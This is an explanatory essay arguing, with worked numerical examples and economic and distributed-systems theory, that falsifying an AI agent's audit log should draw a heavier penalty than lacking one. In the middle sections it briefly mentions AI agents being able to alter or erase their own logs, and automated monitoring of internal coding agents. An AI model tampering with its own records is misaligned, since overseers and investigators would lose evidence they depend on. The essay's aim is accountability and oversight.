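# Why falsifying an AI audit trail should cost more than lacking one

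## What is an AI audit trail, and what counts as falsifying or lacking one?

An AI audit trail is the set of records a company keeps so that an outsider can check what an AI system did and what people did to it. The outsider might be a regulator, a court, an insurer or a customer who lost money. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines the trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical facts (which model version was running, what data it was trained on) to human decisions (who approved it, who waived a rule). "Tamper-evident" means that an outsider can detect later changes, even if nothing prevents them.

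An audit trail consists mostly of logs. A log is a file in which software automatically records events in time order. Each entry holds information about one event, meaning something observable that happened in a computer system (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*).

Suppose a business lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. An agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it through other software, in this case a bank's payment service. The agent sends $4 million to the wrong accounts, and an investigator asks the business for the log to find out what the agent had read, which checks ran, whether a person approved the payments and where the money went. The business is the agent's operator. The company that trained the underlying model is a frontier developer if the model is among the most capable general-purpose ones.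 The two companies keep quite different records.

### What developers and operators write down

A frontier developer's records start before the model exists. For a training run, Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to include the sources and licences of the data, the filtering steps, enough of the configuration to repeat the run, and the approval to start it. If someone excused a data source from the usual rules, the trail should include that waiver too. It should record the scope of safety tests as well as their results, so that a later reader can tell what nobody tested. It should also show who decided to release the model, for which uses and on what conditions.

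Developers also use their own models in-house, where outsiders see least. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) lists what a developer could report about this use: the tasks the models do, whether they run for seconds or days without steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the company logs the models' interactions. A company can't report such figures honestly unless it has kept the underlying records. Some of those records exist. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), an automated system at OpenAI reviews the tool use and reasoning in internal coding agents' sessions after they end, and passes suspicious cases to people.

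Incidents have separate records. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commit to documenting a serious incident's dates, the harm, the chain of events that led to it and the root cause, including any safeguard that failed.

The operator's log is narrower and much denser. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight things for every action an agent takes. For the payment agent they would be:

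- the payment that the model proposed
- the automatic checks that ran on it, with their verdicts
- the person who approved it, and the prompt that person saw
- the command that actually went out
- what changed as a result
- the documents and data the agent had drawn on
- the versions of the software involved
- if another agent handed over the task, which agent that was and how much authority it passed on

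Keeping the proposed payment apart from the executed one looks fussy until the account number in the two doesn't match.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal to the body that writes internet standards, includes a sample log of an agent transferring 500 pounds. Its six entries cover 1.21 seconds. The session opens, the agent calls a service that screens for sanctions, the service replies "clear", the agent decides to approve with a confidence of 0.97, the transfer goes out, and the session closes. No human appears in the log. It includes an entry for the screening service's reply but not for the payment service's, although the format provides for one.

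A record counts as missing only if there was a stated duty to keep it, and the field has not settled what that duty should cover. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the report on agents that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, want logs to capture the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the reasoning out because it varies between models, raises privacy problems and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Sharif's proposal lapsed in September 2026. Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard for AI logging had reached its final draft in June, but that neither it nor its European counterpart was finished. An operator who logs little where nobody required more is therefore not missing a record in the legal sense.

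### One entry, from the event to the reader

An entry in the trail might record how much money an agent sent, to which account, and who approved it. The entry must pass through several stages before an investigator can use it, and it can fail at any of them.

The event comes first, and the recorder may not capture it. If the agent can reach the bank by a route that the recorder doesn't monitor, no entry exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. The system protects the entries it receives but can do nothing about events that never reach it.

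Software then writes the entry, sometimes wrongly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (2006) warns that an inaccurate clock can make one event appear to happen 45 seconds before another when it happened two minutes after. For the payment agent, an error of that size could make an approval given after the transfer appear to come before it. Fields can also be missing. If one program records the network address but not the user, and another records the user but not the address, nobody can match their entries. If the agent crashes, Sharif's format calls for a recovery entry that documents the gap once the agent resumes.

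Once an entry is stored, anyone who can write to the file can change or delete it. NIST notes that many rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine, are designed partly to scrub logs. AI agents may also be able to alter their own logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a call from NIST's cybersecurity centre for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with, since an attacker who took over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. Cryptographic links between entries, known as hash chains, can make such changes detectable.

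An audit trail can lose good entries through routine deletion. A complete log of a payment agent may contain personal data and access credentials, which makes it worth stealing, so operators have good reason to delete logs on a schedule. Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for systems that EU law classes as high-risk and for six months otherwise. Under the EU code, incident files should be kept for at least five years, and descriptions of a model's tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If the $4 million error is discovered in the seventh month, an operator on a six-month schedule may already have deleted the logs without breaking any rule. A legal order to preserve records overrides the schedule, and Scarfone and Souppaya advise organisations to plan in advance how to carry one out.

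Production means handing the record over, and the operator chooses what to include. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry separately, so that an auditor looking into three events out of a thousand gets only the keys to those three. This protects privacy, but someone has to choose the three events. A partial record is not false if it is labelled as an extract, and it is often the proper one to hand over. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a person affected by an agent's action see only that action, the claimed basis for it, the responsible provider and the remedy.

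Last, an investigator has to be able to find and understand what the log records. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for decisions by automatic checks, queries on structured entries returned nothing irrelevant, while a plain text search had a precision of 0.013, or about one useful hit in 77. A searchable log may still lack information the investigator needs. In Sharif's sample, the entry for the transfer contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the payment instruction, rather than the account number. She could use the hash to confirm a copy of the instruction found elsewhere, but not to work out what the instruction was. Even a complete, readable log gives only the order of events, which, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, doesn't establish that one event caused another.

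### Eight cases

The table lists the ways an investigator can end up without a complete and accurate log, ordered roughly from innocent to fraudulent. One case in the middle is honest but often confused with the cases next to it.

| Case | What happened to the payment agent's log | What the investigator gets | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never made | The operator never switched logging on | No log | Missing |
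| Expired | The operator deleted the log when the required period ended | No log, and a schedule that explains why | No breach; missing if the operator deleted it early |
| Lost by accident | A disk failed and the operator had no backup | A visible gap | Missing |
| Deliberately destroyed | A manager wiped the log after the investigator called | A visible gap | Destroyed |
| Openly corrected | The operator fixed a wrong timestamp and marked the fix | A log with a marked change | Honest record |
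| Silently thinned out | An employee removed two entries in which a fraud check had flagged the accounts | A log that looks whole | Falsified |
| Altered | An employee moved the time of an approval from after the transfer to before it | A log that looks whole | Falsified |
| Invented | An employee wrote an approval that nobody gave | A log that looks whole | Falsified |

Open corrections should be protected because accurate records need them. The hardest case is when privacy law requires the operator to erase an entry. In Sharif's format, the operator then destroys the content but leaves a "tombstone" that shows investigators the entry's original identifier and time, the kind of action it described, and when and why it was deleted. If the operator lies about the reason, the tombstone is itself a falsified record.

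Silent thinning, which means deleting entries and presenting the rest as the full log, falsifies an audit trail even though every remaining entry may be true. People misclassify it as lacking a record because entries are missing. But an investigator also relies on the absence of an entry to tell her that something did not happen. If an employee cuts the two fraud warnings and hands over the rest as the full log, she will wrongly conclude that no check flagged the payments, just as if he had typed "no warnings" into the file. If he had left a visible gap at 14:03, she would know that the record of that time was missing and could ask the bank what happened.

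The same log can therefore count as merely incomplete or as falsified, depending on how the operator presents it. Suppose the operator had a duty to log failed checks but set its recorder from the start to skip them. If it discloses the setting when it hands over the log, the skipped entries are missing records. If it knowingly presents the log as complete, it has falsified the record, even though nobody removed anything. Any rule on falsification has to consider what the operator said about the log as well as what the log contains.

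Deliberate destruction falls between the two classes. It leaves the investigator with a visible gap, as a dead disk does, and sometimes she can also see who made it. NIST's guide reproduces a Windows entry from March 2006 with the description "The audit log was cleared" and, below it, the user account involved. Yet the manager who wiped the log wanted to keep the truth from her, as the forger does. Grading penalties by harm alone would put this manager next to the operator with no backup, while grading by state of mind alone would put him next to the inventor of approvals. Neither looks right, so destroyed records need a class of their own.

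### The thesis, and two doubts about it

Most of the argument from here on relies on four legal terms. A civil penalty is a sum that a regulator or court makes a wrongdoer pay without a criminal conviction. A criminal penalty is a punishment, such as a fine or prison, that follows a conviction. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, as when an operator never tests its backups. Intent means acting on purpose, as when the employee cut the fraud warnings so that the investigator would not see them. A negligent operator with a bad clock and an employee who falsifies the time on purpose could produce identical log entries.

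The thesis is that the penalty for falsifying an audit trail should exceed the penalty for lacking one by enough that a company with a gap in its log is better off admitting the gap than fabricating entries to fill it.

A heavier penalty for falsifying logs raises two serious doubts. The first is that companies may respond by keeping no logs, since a company without a log cannot falsify it. If a missing log brings only a small penalty compared with the ruinous one for a false log, a cautious lawyer might advise the payment operator to record as little as the law allows, or even less. Honest operators might do the same if they fear that a regulator will mistake wrong timestamps from a faulty clock for forgery. The second is that the heavier penalty may make tamperers more careful without stopping them. An employee who would have deleted only two entries now has a reason to rewrite the rest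 of the file to match, and the investigator, who might have caught the deletions, gets a log with nothing visibly wrong in it.

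## Why would a false record do more harm than a missing one?

If an investigator asks the payment operator for its log and gets nothing, she knows the evidence is missing. She can go to the bank instead, and she has a reason to distrust the operator. If she gets a falsified log, she thinks she has her answer and stops looking. This is the argument from information for treating falsification as the worse offence. Because it concerns what the investigator ends up believing, we can quantify it with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

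### A thousand misdirected payments

Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators handle 1,000 cases like the $4 million one. In 300 of them the operator was at fault, for example by letting the agent pay without the required approval. In the other 700 the cause lay elsewhere, perhaps at the bank. Of the operators at fault, 40% produce no log, 40% produce an accurate log that shows the fault, and 20% produce a falsified log that shows no fault. Of the operators not at fault, 10% have no log and 90% produce an accurate log that shows no fault.

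| What the investigator gets | Operators at fault | Faultless operators | Chance of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| Honest log showing the fault | 120 | 0 | 100% |
| Clean log | 60 (falsified) | 630 (true) | 9% |

Before she asked for anything, the investigator put the chance of fault at 30%. If the log is missing, Bayes' rule raises that to (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.19, or 63%. This is far from proof, since 190 of every 1,000 operators would have no log, and 70 of those 190 would have done nothing wrong. If the log is clean, the chance of fault falls to (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.69, or just under 9%. It would fall to zero if nobody could falsify a log, because only faultless operators could then produce a clean one.

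Her beliefs determine which operators she checks. Suppose checking the bank's own records costs $50,000 and always shows whether there was a fault, and finding a fault is worth $400,000 in recovered money and prevented repeats. A check is then worthwhile whenever the chance of fault exceeds 12.5%. She checks every operator without a log but closes the file on every operator with a clean one, because the expected gain from checking is only about $35,000, less than the check costs. At her original estimate of 30%, she would have checked them all, so she would have done better with the 60 falsifiers if she had never seen a log.

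Compared with a true log, a missing log costs her $50,000 for one check, while a falsified log costs her $400,000, the value of everything the true log would have revealed. The eightfold difference depends on prices I invented, but a falsified log would still cost more at other prices, since nobody would pay for a check that cost more than the fault was worth.

A false entry can also lead an investigator to suspect the wrong person, because an employee who invents an approval has to name someone as the approver.

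### What falsifiers cost everyone else

The investigator has to allow a 9% chance that each of the 630 faultless operators with true logs is lying. That is too low to justify a check, so she leaves them alone. If the number of falsifiers rose from 60 to 90, the chance would rise to 90 in 720, or 12.5%, the point at which a check is worth its price. Beyond that point she would have to check every clean log, at a cost of more than $36 million, and honest operators would go through an inquiry that their logs should have spared them. Some would then question whether keeping logs is worth the money.

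Operators who withhold their logs also hurt others. If the 60 falsifiers had produced no logs instead, the chance of fault among operators without logs would have risen from 63% to 72%, making the 70 innocent ones look more suspect. But the investigator would have checked those 70 anyway, and the check would have cleared them.

Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, describe a similar problem with criminal suspects. They argue that if courts could hold silence against suspects, guilty ones would lie whenever they thought the lie was safe. Jurors who understood this would discount every uncorroborated story, including the true ones. A right to silence gives guilty suspects a better option than imitating innocent ones. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, built a formal model in which suspects know whether they are guilty but not what witnesses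 have told the police. In this model, too, the right can reduce convictions of innocent suspects who tell the truth.

The same thing can happen with logs if the penalty for a missing one is too high. If it is so heavy that all 120 guilty operators who had kept quiet falsify logs instead, 180 of the 810 clean logs are false, and the chance that a clean log hides a fault rises to 22%. The 70 faultless operators are the only ones still without a log, so the penalty falls entirely on them. Both models assume calculating suspects, but most real suspects talk to the police anyway. A company that consults its lawyers before producing a log probably fits that assumption better than a frightened person in an interview room.

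### Why silence usually counts against the silent

In the example, I assumed that guilty operators lack logs more often than faultless ones. Two economic models from 1981 explain why an interested party's silence should be evidence against it even without that assumption.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may keep quiet about the number, but he may not lie. If he puts no label on a box, a sensible buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If he writes "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he discloses the true number.

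In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full truth would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so if his opinion is never too low, it must be right every time.

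By this argument, operators would produce their logs one by one, starting with the cleanest. Suppose four operators hold logs with zero, one, two and three ignored fraud warnings. The operator with none produces its log first. That makes the average among the silent operators worse, so the operator with one warning produces its log to avoid being lumped with the others, and then the operator with two does the same. The operator with three has nothing to gain by producing its log, and everyone can guess that it is silent because its log is the worst.

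If operators could forge logs at no risk, one with three warnings would hand over a log showing none. A clean log would then prove nothing, so an honest operator would gain nothing by producing its own, and the unravelling would never start. The mechanism therefore depends on the ban on lying. Grossman assumed truthful disclosure partly because he wanted to know what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. In his model it adds nothing, because sellers volunteer the facts anyway. A duty to keep logs can still matter, because Grossman's seller already knows how many apples he has, while an operator that never switched logging on has nothing to disclose. But his reasoning still implies that a credible penalty for false logs makes missing logs more informative too.

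Silence is much weaker evidence when the reader can't tell whether a record exists. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves the case where the buyer can't to others. Shavell (1989), in *Optimal Sanctions and the Incentive to Provide Evidence to Legal Tribunals*, considers how heavily to punish silence. If a tribunal knows that a party holds the evidence, the penalty for silence should exceed any penalty the evidence could bring, so that the party produces it. If some parties have no evidence to produce, a penalty that high also falls on them, and the fear of it discourages useful activity.

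In his worked example, firms may do harm, and each can prove how much with probability r. If both the harm and the firms' benefits are spread evenly between zero and $4 million, his condition sets the best penalty for silence at $4 million / (1 + (1 − r)^1.5). When every firm can prove its harm, the penalty is $4 million, the most harm any firm could have done. When half can, it is about $3 million, and when none can, it is $2 million, the average harm. The $3 million penalty is easier on firms that have no evidence, but firms that did more than $3 million of harm will keep quiet even if they have evidence.

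The inference also fails when the reader can't tell that anything is missing. In a variant of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An auditor who reads three entries that the operator picked from a thousand can assume the same about the other 997, but only if she knows that there are a thousand. If an employee secretly deletes entries and renumbers the rest, she has no reason to be suspicious, and withholding entries misleads her as effectively as lying would.

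Real readers are more trusting than the readers in the two models. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, whereas the models predict that they would disclose everything. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. A customer who asks for a log once in her life gets no such feedback, unlike an investigator who reads logs for a living. But even if she draws no conclusion from a missing log, her estimate of the chance that the operator is guilty stays at 30%. If the operator is guilty, that is closer to the truth than the 9% she would reach from a forged log.

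### Lying machines and crashed machines

Computer scientists have worked out how much more trouble false messages cause than missing ones in a network of computers. A bank, for example, may keep its ledger on several machines that must agree on the order of payments even if some of them fail. A crashed machine stops responding, but one that engineers call "Byzantine" may send anything, including different answers to different machines.

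Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, proved how many machines a system needs to reach agreement when messages may be late by an unknown amount. The system needs 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f that crash, but 3f + 1 to tolerate f that send false messages. For ten faulty machines, that is 21 machines in the first case and 31 in the second.

A counting argument shows where the extra f comes from. To tolerate f faulty machines, a system of n machines must be able to act after hearing from only n − f of them, because a slow machine looks just like a dead one. Suppose one group of that size approves payment A while another approves a conflicting payment B. The two groups share at least n − 2f machines. If machines only crash, one shared machine is enough to prevent the conflict, since it will back only one payment, so n must be at least 2f + 1.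 If machines lie, all f liars may be in the overlap and back A to one group and B to the other. The overlap then needs at least f + 1 machines to include an honest one, so n must be at least 3f + 1. This bound still applies to working systems. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of the protocol behind the Cosmos Hub blockchain, reports that the protocol tolerates liars with strictly less than one-third of the voting power.

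In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a commander orders two lieutenants to attack, and one lieutenant, a traitor, tells the other that the order was to retreat. The loyal lieutenant can't tell whether his colleague is lying or the commander gave two different orders. A traitor who sends nothing is easier to handle, because the paper assumes that recipients can detect a missing message, and a lieutenant who hears nothing from the commander follows a default order. A detectable missing message corresponds to a visible gap in a log.

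Whether a system needs more machines to survive false messages than to survive crashes depends on conditions. Dwork and colleagues show that it doesn't when messages arrive within a known time and machines sign them with signatures that nobody can forge. The system can then survive any number of faulty machines, whether they crash or send false messages. When messages may be late, signatures alone don't help. But *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) gives each machine a small trusted log that it can add to but not rewrite, so it can't give two machines different answers unnoticed. This reduces the number of machines needed to tolerate f faulty ones from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1, which *uBFT* (2022) points out is the same number as for crashes. Engineers still argue about how well such designs perform in practice, and *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) defends them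 against a critique of their responsiveness, safety and ability to work in parallel.

I would take the ranking of harms from this literature but not the ratio between them, because the theorems count the machines needed for agreement, and machines can agree on something false. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a trusted log can still give a wrong answer, provided that it gives everybody the same one. The investigator is also worse off than the bank, because she often has a single log from a single operator and no honest majority to outvote it. Much of the extra harm from lying comes from the liar's freedom to tell each listener a different story, and that harm shrinks when records are hard to rewrite.

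### When a missing record is just as bad, or worse

So far the investigator could always turn to the bank. But suppose she wants to know which document misled the agent, and only the operator could have recorded that. A check would then find nothing, so an operator at fault escapes whether it falsified its log or never kept one. She is still better off with no log than a false one, because she knows the information is missing, and a court may hold the gap against the operator. For other purposes, though, a falsified log can be more useful than none. The employee who deleted the two fraud warnings left the account numbers, the times and the model version in place, and someone trying to trace the $4 million could use all of them.

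Missing logs also do more harm when they are widespread. If faultless operators lack logs as often as guilty ones, a missing log is what Milgrom calls neutral news, and the investigator's estimate stays at 30%. Parts of the AI industry may be close to this now, since many operators can lawfully log very little.

| Situation | Checks made | Faults found | Value after paying for checks |
|---|---|---|---|
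| Nobody falsifies; the 60 withhold their logs instead | 250 | 300 | $107.5 million |
| 60 operators falsify | 190 | 240 | $86.5 million |
| Nobody keeps logs | 1,000 | 300 | $70 million |

Having no logs at all does more total harm than having 60 forgers. Each forger does far more damage than an operator without a log, but in the last row 750 operators that would otherwise have produced a log no longer do. This is a reason to take seriously the worry that harsh penalties for falsification might scare companies out of logging. A rule that prevented all 60 forgeries would gain $21 million. At $50,000 for each lost log, it would do more harm than good if it also drove more than 420 other operators to stop keeping logs.

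The third exception is a falsified log whose original survives, perhaps in a backup that the employee couldn't reach. The investigator can then undo the damage, which she couldn't do if the log had never existed. But she has no particular reason to fetch the backup of a log that looks clean, so whether she checks depends on the price. At $50,000 per comparison, she wouldn't. At $10,000, she would compare all 690 clean logs for $6.9 million, find the 60 forgeries and recover $24 million, which would reduce the loss from falsification from $21 million to about $4 million.

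## How large should the gap be, according to the economics of penalties?

So far the burden of a missing or falsified log has fallen on the investigator and the people she protects. A penalty shifts it to the operator. How large the penalty needs to be depends on how often the operator gets caught. To a company that cares only about averages, a $1 million fine paid one time in five is no worse than a certain fine of $200,000. Economists have built a theory of penalties on this observation, and it can give a rough estimate of the gap between the penalties for falsifying a log and for lacking one.

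### Harm divided by the chance of detection

The theory's best-known rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If an act does $100 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be $400. Offenders then pay $100 on average, so they commit the act only if they gain more than $100 from it. Many people call this Becker's rule, after the economist whose 1968 article revived the subject, but Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, derived the more general condition that the value of the penalties should equal the harm that one more offence does. The fine equals the harm only when conviction is certain. Becker also included the cost of catching offenders in what they should pay.

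In the example of the thousand payments, a missing log cost the investigator $50,000 and a falsified one $400,000. Suppose she notices 90% of missing logs but only 20% of falsified ones. The rule then gives a fine of about $56,000 for a missing log and $2 million for a falsified one, 36 times as much. The difference in harm accounts for a factor of eight and the difference in detection for a factor of 4.5.

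Carried to its limit, Becker's reasoning leads to the largest possible fines and very little detection, because investigators cost money while raising a fine costs almost nothing. A $4 million fine that one forger in ten pays deters as well as a $2 million fine that one in five pays, and it takes fewer investigators. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons to stop short of that limit. One is that a small chance of ruin harms people who dislike risk by more than the money they can expect to lose.

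The harm rule is flawed for forgery because it counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, and so lets offenders go ahead whenever they gain more than others lose. An operator that can escape a $4 million liability by forging a log would accept a one-in-five chance of a $2 million fine. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, objected to counting such gains at all, and asked what evidence there was that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gets from the crime. His objection fits forgery well, because an operator that escapes a liability leaves somebody else with the loss and makes society no richer. Becker himself found that if an offence always does more harm than it brings the offender, and if enforcement is free, the best penalty is one high enough to stop the offence altogether. For a forged log, that means a penalty larger than what the operator saves by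 forging.

### Why equal penalties invite the worse act

Stigler also explained why the law can't impose the maximum penalty for everything. If a thief will lose his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. If the law executes people for a minor assault, an attacker has no reason to stop short of murder. Punishing worse acts more severely leads people who are going to offend anyway to choose the lesser offense, an effect economists call "marginal deterrence."

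A law that imposed the same heavy penalty for missing and falsified logs would give operators no extra reason to avoid falsification. An operator with a damaging log would falsify it, because a forged log is less likely to be discovered than a missing one.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that marginal deterrence can conflict with deterrence overall. To leave room for a much higher penalty for the worse act, lawmakers may have to set the penalty for the lesser act so low that it deters hardly anyone. They add that enforcers can avoid this problem by looking harder for the worse act. For example, police can discourage kidnappers from killing their victims by putting more effort into catching those who do.

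### The payment operator's three options

Suppose the payment agent has sent $4 million to the wrong accounts because the operator let it skip an approval, and only the log shows this. The operator can hand over the honest log and pay the $4 million. It can have no log to hand over, in which case nobody can prove the fault, but there is a 90% chance that the investigator notices the log is missing and penalises the operator for that. Or it can falsify the log. The investigator then has a 20% chance of finding out, and if she does, the operator owes the $4 million plus a penalty for the falsification. Assume that the operator cares only about its average cost, that forging is free, and that the operator can pay whatever it owes.

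Having no log must cost at least as much on average as having an honest one. If A is the penalty for absence, 0.9 × A must reach $4 million, so A must be at least about $4.44 million. If F is the added penalty for falsification, 0.2 × ($4 million + F) must also reach $4 million, so F must be at least $16 million. At these amounts, all three choices cost the operator the same on average. If both penalties are higher, honesty is the cheapest choice.

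| Penalty for no log | Added penalty for a false log | Chance of catching a forgery | Average cost of honest log | Average cost of no log | Average cost of false log | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.44m | $4.44m | 20% | $4m | $4m | $1.7m | False log |
| $4.44m | $16m | 20% | $4m | $4m | $4m | All equal |
| $1m | $16m | 20% | $4m | $0.9m | $4m | No log |
| $1m | $100m | 20% | $4m | $0.9m | $20.8m | No log |
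| $4.44m | $1m | 80% | $4m | $4m | $4m | All equal |

With equal penalties, the operator behaves like Stigler's thief and commits the worse act, falsification. If the penalty for having no log is only $1 million, the operator produces no log however large the penalty for falsification, F, because it can pay the $1 million instead. Raising F from $16 million to $100 million makes no difference. The worry that harsh penalties for false logs will leave investigators with no logs is therefore justified when the penalty for absence is low.

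The $4.44 million follows Shavell's rule for punishing the silence of a party known to hold the evidence, adjusted for the one absence in ten that nobody notices. Shavell also shows how the treatment of evidence affects conduct. In his example, an embezzler could steal 80 and would face a penalty of 100 for complete silence. He may be able to name his accomplice, reveal the amount, or do both, and each disclosure reduces the penalty. If he is equally likely to have both pieces of evidence, either one alone, or neither, he pays 52.5 on average and still gains 27.5 from the theft. An operator that expects a lighter penalty for producing part of a log may be careless about approvals for the same reason.

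The penalty for never switching logging on may not need to be as high as $4.44 million. Before anything goes wrong, an operator might put the chance of a $4 million fault at 1% a year, so keeping a log exposes it to an average liability of $40,000 a year. If routine inspections catch 90% of missing logs, a penalty of about $44,000 is enough to make logging worthwhile. If inspectors look only after an accident, the operator is as unlikely to face the penalty as the liability, so the penalty has to return to $4.44 million. Routine inspection would therefore let lawmakers set a much lower penalty for never keeping a log than for deleting one after a loss.

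An operator whose disk has failed has no log to hide, but it could invent one to avoid the penalty for the gap. It is certain to pay if it admits the gap but would pay only one time in five if it forged a log, so the total penalty for forging must be at least five times the penalty for the gap. That is about $22 million if the gap costs $4.44 million, but only $500,000 if an honest accident costs $100,000. Leniency towards accidents therefore makes forgery easier to deter, and a discount for reporting the gap would lower the required penalty further.

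Investigators also make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell explain that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence because they narrow the difference between obeying the law and breaking it. Suppose investigators mistake 2% of honest logs for forgeries, perhaps because of a faulty clock. The added penalty for falsification must then rise from $16 million to about $17.8 million, and the penalty for absence to about $4.8 million. The greater worry is that each innocent operator that produces a log now faces an average of $356,000 in wrongful penalties, and would do better to have no log if absence cost less than about $395,000.

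The large fines also work only if the operator can pay them. If a company has only $10 million and a 20% chance of being caught, its expected fine for a forgery is at most $2 million, and it will forge no matter how large a fine the statute sets. The investigator would have to catch 40% of forgeries to make honesty cheaper. The alternative is prison for the people responsible, which Polinsky and Shavell would use only once fines have exhausted the offender's wealth and only if the harm prevented is great enough.

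### What better detection leaves of the gap

The last row of the table matters most in practice. If a tamper-evident log raises the chance of catching a forgery from 20% to 80%, the added penalty can fall from $16 million to $1 million. A forger who gets caught must owe a total of $4 million divided by the chance of detection, including both the original liability and the added penalty. The total is $20 million at 20%, $8 million at 50% and $5 million at 80%. At 90% it is $4.44 million, the same as the penalty for having no log.

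In this model, the gap exists only because forged audit trails are harder to catch than missing ones. The deterrence case for a large gap weakens as detection of forgeries improves, and it disappears if forged and missing trails are equally likely to be caught.

The arguments from harm and blame remain. An undetected forgery still misleads the investigator. At 80% detection, the harm rule gives a fine of $500,000 for a falsified log and $56,000 for a missing one, a ratio of nine instead of 36. A forger also intends to deceive, while an operator without a log may only have been careless. People can reasonably think that deceit deserves more punishment even when it is easy to catch, though blame gives no formula for how much more.

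There is also some evidence that the chance of punishment matters more than its size. Becker reports two studies of seven felonies across American states, in which a higher chance of conviction usually reduced crime more than a heavier punishment did. Those studies date from the 1960s and cover crimes such as burglary and robbery, so they are weak evidence of how a company with lawyers would respond.

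### Covering up the cover-up

These calculations all treat the chance of detection as fixed, but a forger can spend money to lower it. The economist Arun Malik added this to the theory in 1990. As Sanchirico (2006) explains in *Detection Avoidance*, an offender who faces a $100,000 fine will pay up to $1,000 to reduce the chance of detection by one percentage point. If the fine doubles, so does the amount worth paying. Becker's combination of heavy fines and few investigators therefore costs more than it appears to, because it leads offenders to waste money on hiding. Malik's examples were radar detectors and lobbying for lax enforcement, which are not necessarily illegal.

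Sanchirico, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that a penalty for any act, including a cover-up, encourages those who still commit it to hide it better. If lawmakers punish cover-ups more, offenders have more reason to cover up the cover-up. The rapper Lil' Kim, for example, lied to a grand jury and then lied at her trial about having lied. When the investment bank Morgan Stanley was accused of withholding documents in a fraud case, it withheld documents that the court had ordered it to produce for the hearing on that accusation. For the payment operator, deleting the two fraud warnings is the cover-up, and renumbering the remaining entries and altering the backup to match would hide the deletion.

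In his main example, the law imposes the same $400,000 fine for hiding an offence and for hiding an earlier cover-up, so each percentage point of risk adds $4,000 to an offender's expected fines. If she spends another $1,000 on hiding her cover-up, her chance of being fined for that cover-up falls by two points, which saves her $8,000. But the extra effort may also be discovered, and her chance of being fined for it rises by one point, which costs her $4,000. If lawmakers raise the uniform fine to $1 million, each point is worth $10,000, so the saving grows to $20,000 and the cost to $10,000. Her net gain, before subtracting the $1,000 she spends, rises from $4,000 to $10,000, so the heavier fine gives her a stronger reason to hide the cover-up.

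Sanchirico made up the two-to-one ratio, but he expects the same result in most cases. Someone who has already spent money hiding a cover-up must have expected it to reduce her overall chance of paying a fine. A heavier fine makes that reduction more valuable, and spending another $1,000 would probably reduce her chance in much the same way.

In theory, lawmakers could solve the problem by raising the fine for each further layer, for instance $400,000 for a cover-up, $1 million for hiding the cover-up and $1.6 million for hiding that. A penalty for concealment deters only if it outweighs what concealment saves the offender, which supports penalizing a falsified log more heavily than the fault it conceals. But courts can't reliably tell the layers apart, and offenders have an incentive to pass off a later one as an earlier one. Actual penalties tend to fall with each layer. Sanchirico calculated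 that under the 2005 US federal sentencing guidelines, a typical first-time offender could expect 18 months for obstructing justice, six more for obstructing the investigation of that obstruction, and nothing for further layers.

He finds the same weakness in court remedies that only make the original wrong easier to prove. If the penalty is $500,000 and the court responds to tampering by raising the offender's chance of paying it from 50% to 90%, the tampering costs the offender $200,000 on average, which is less than the full penalty.

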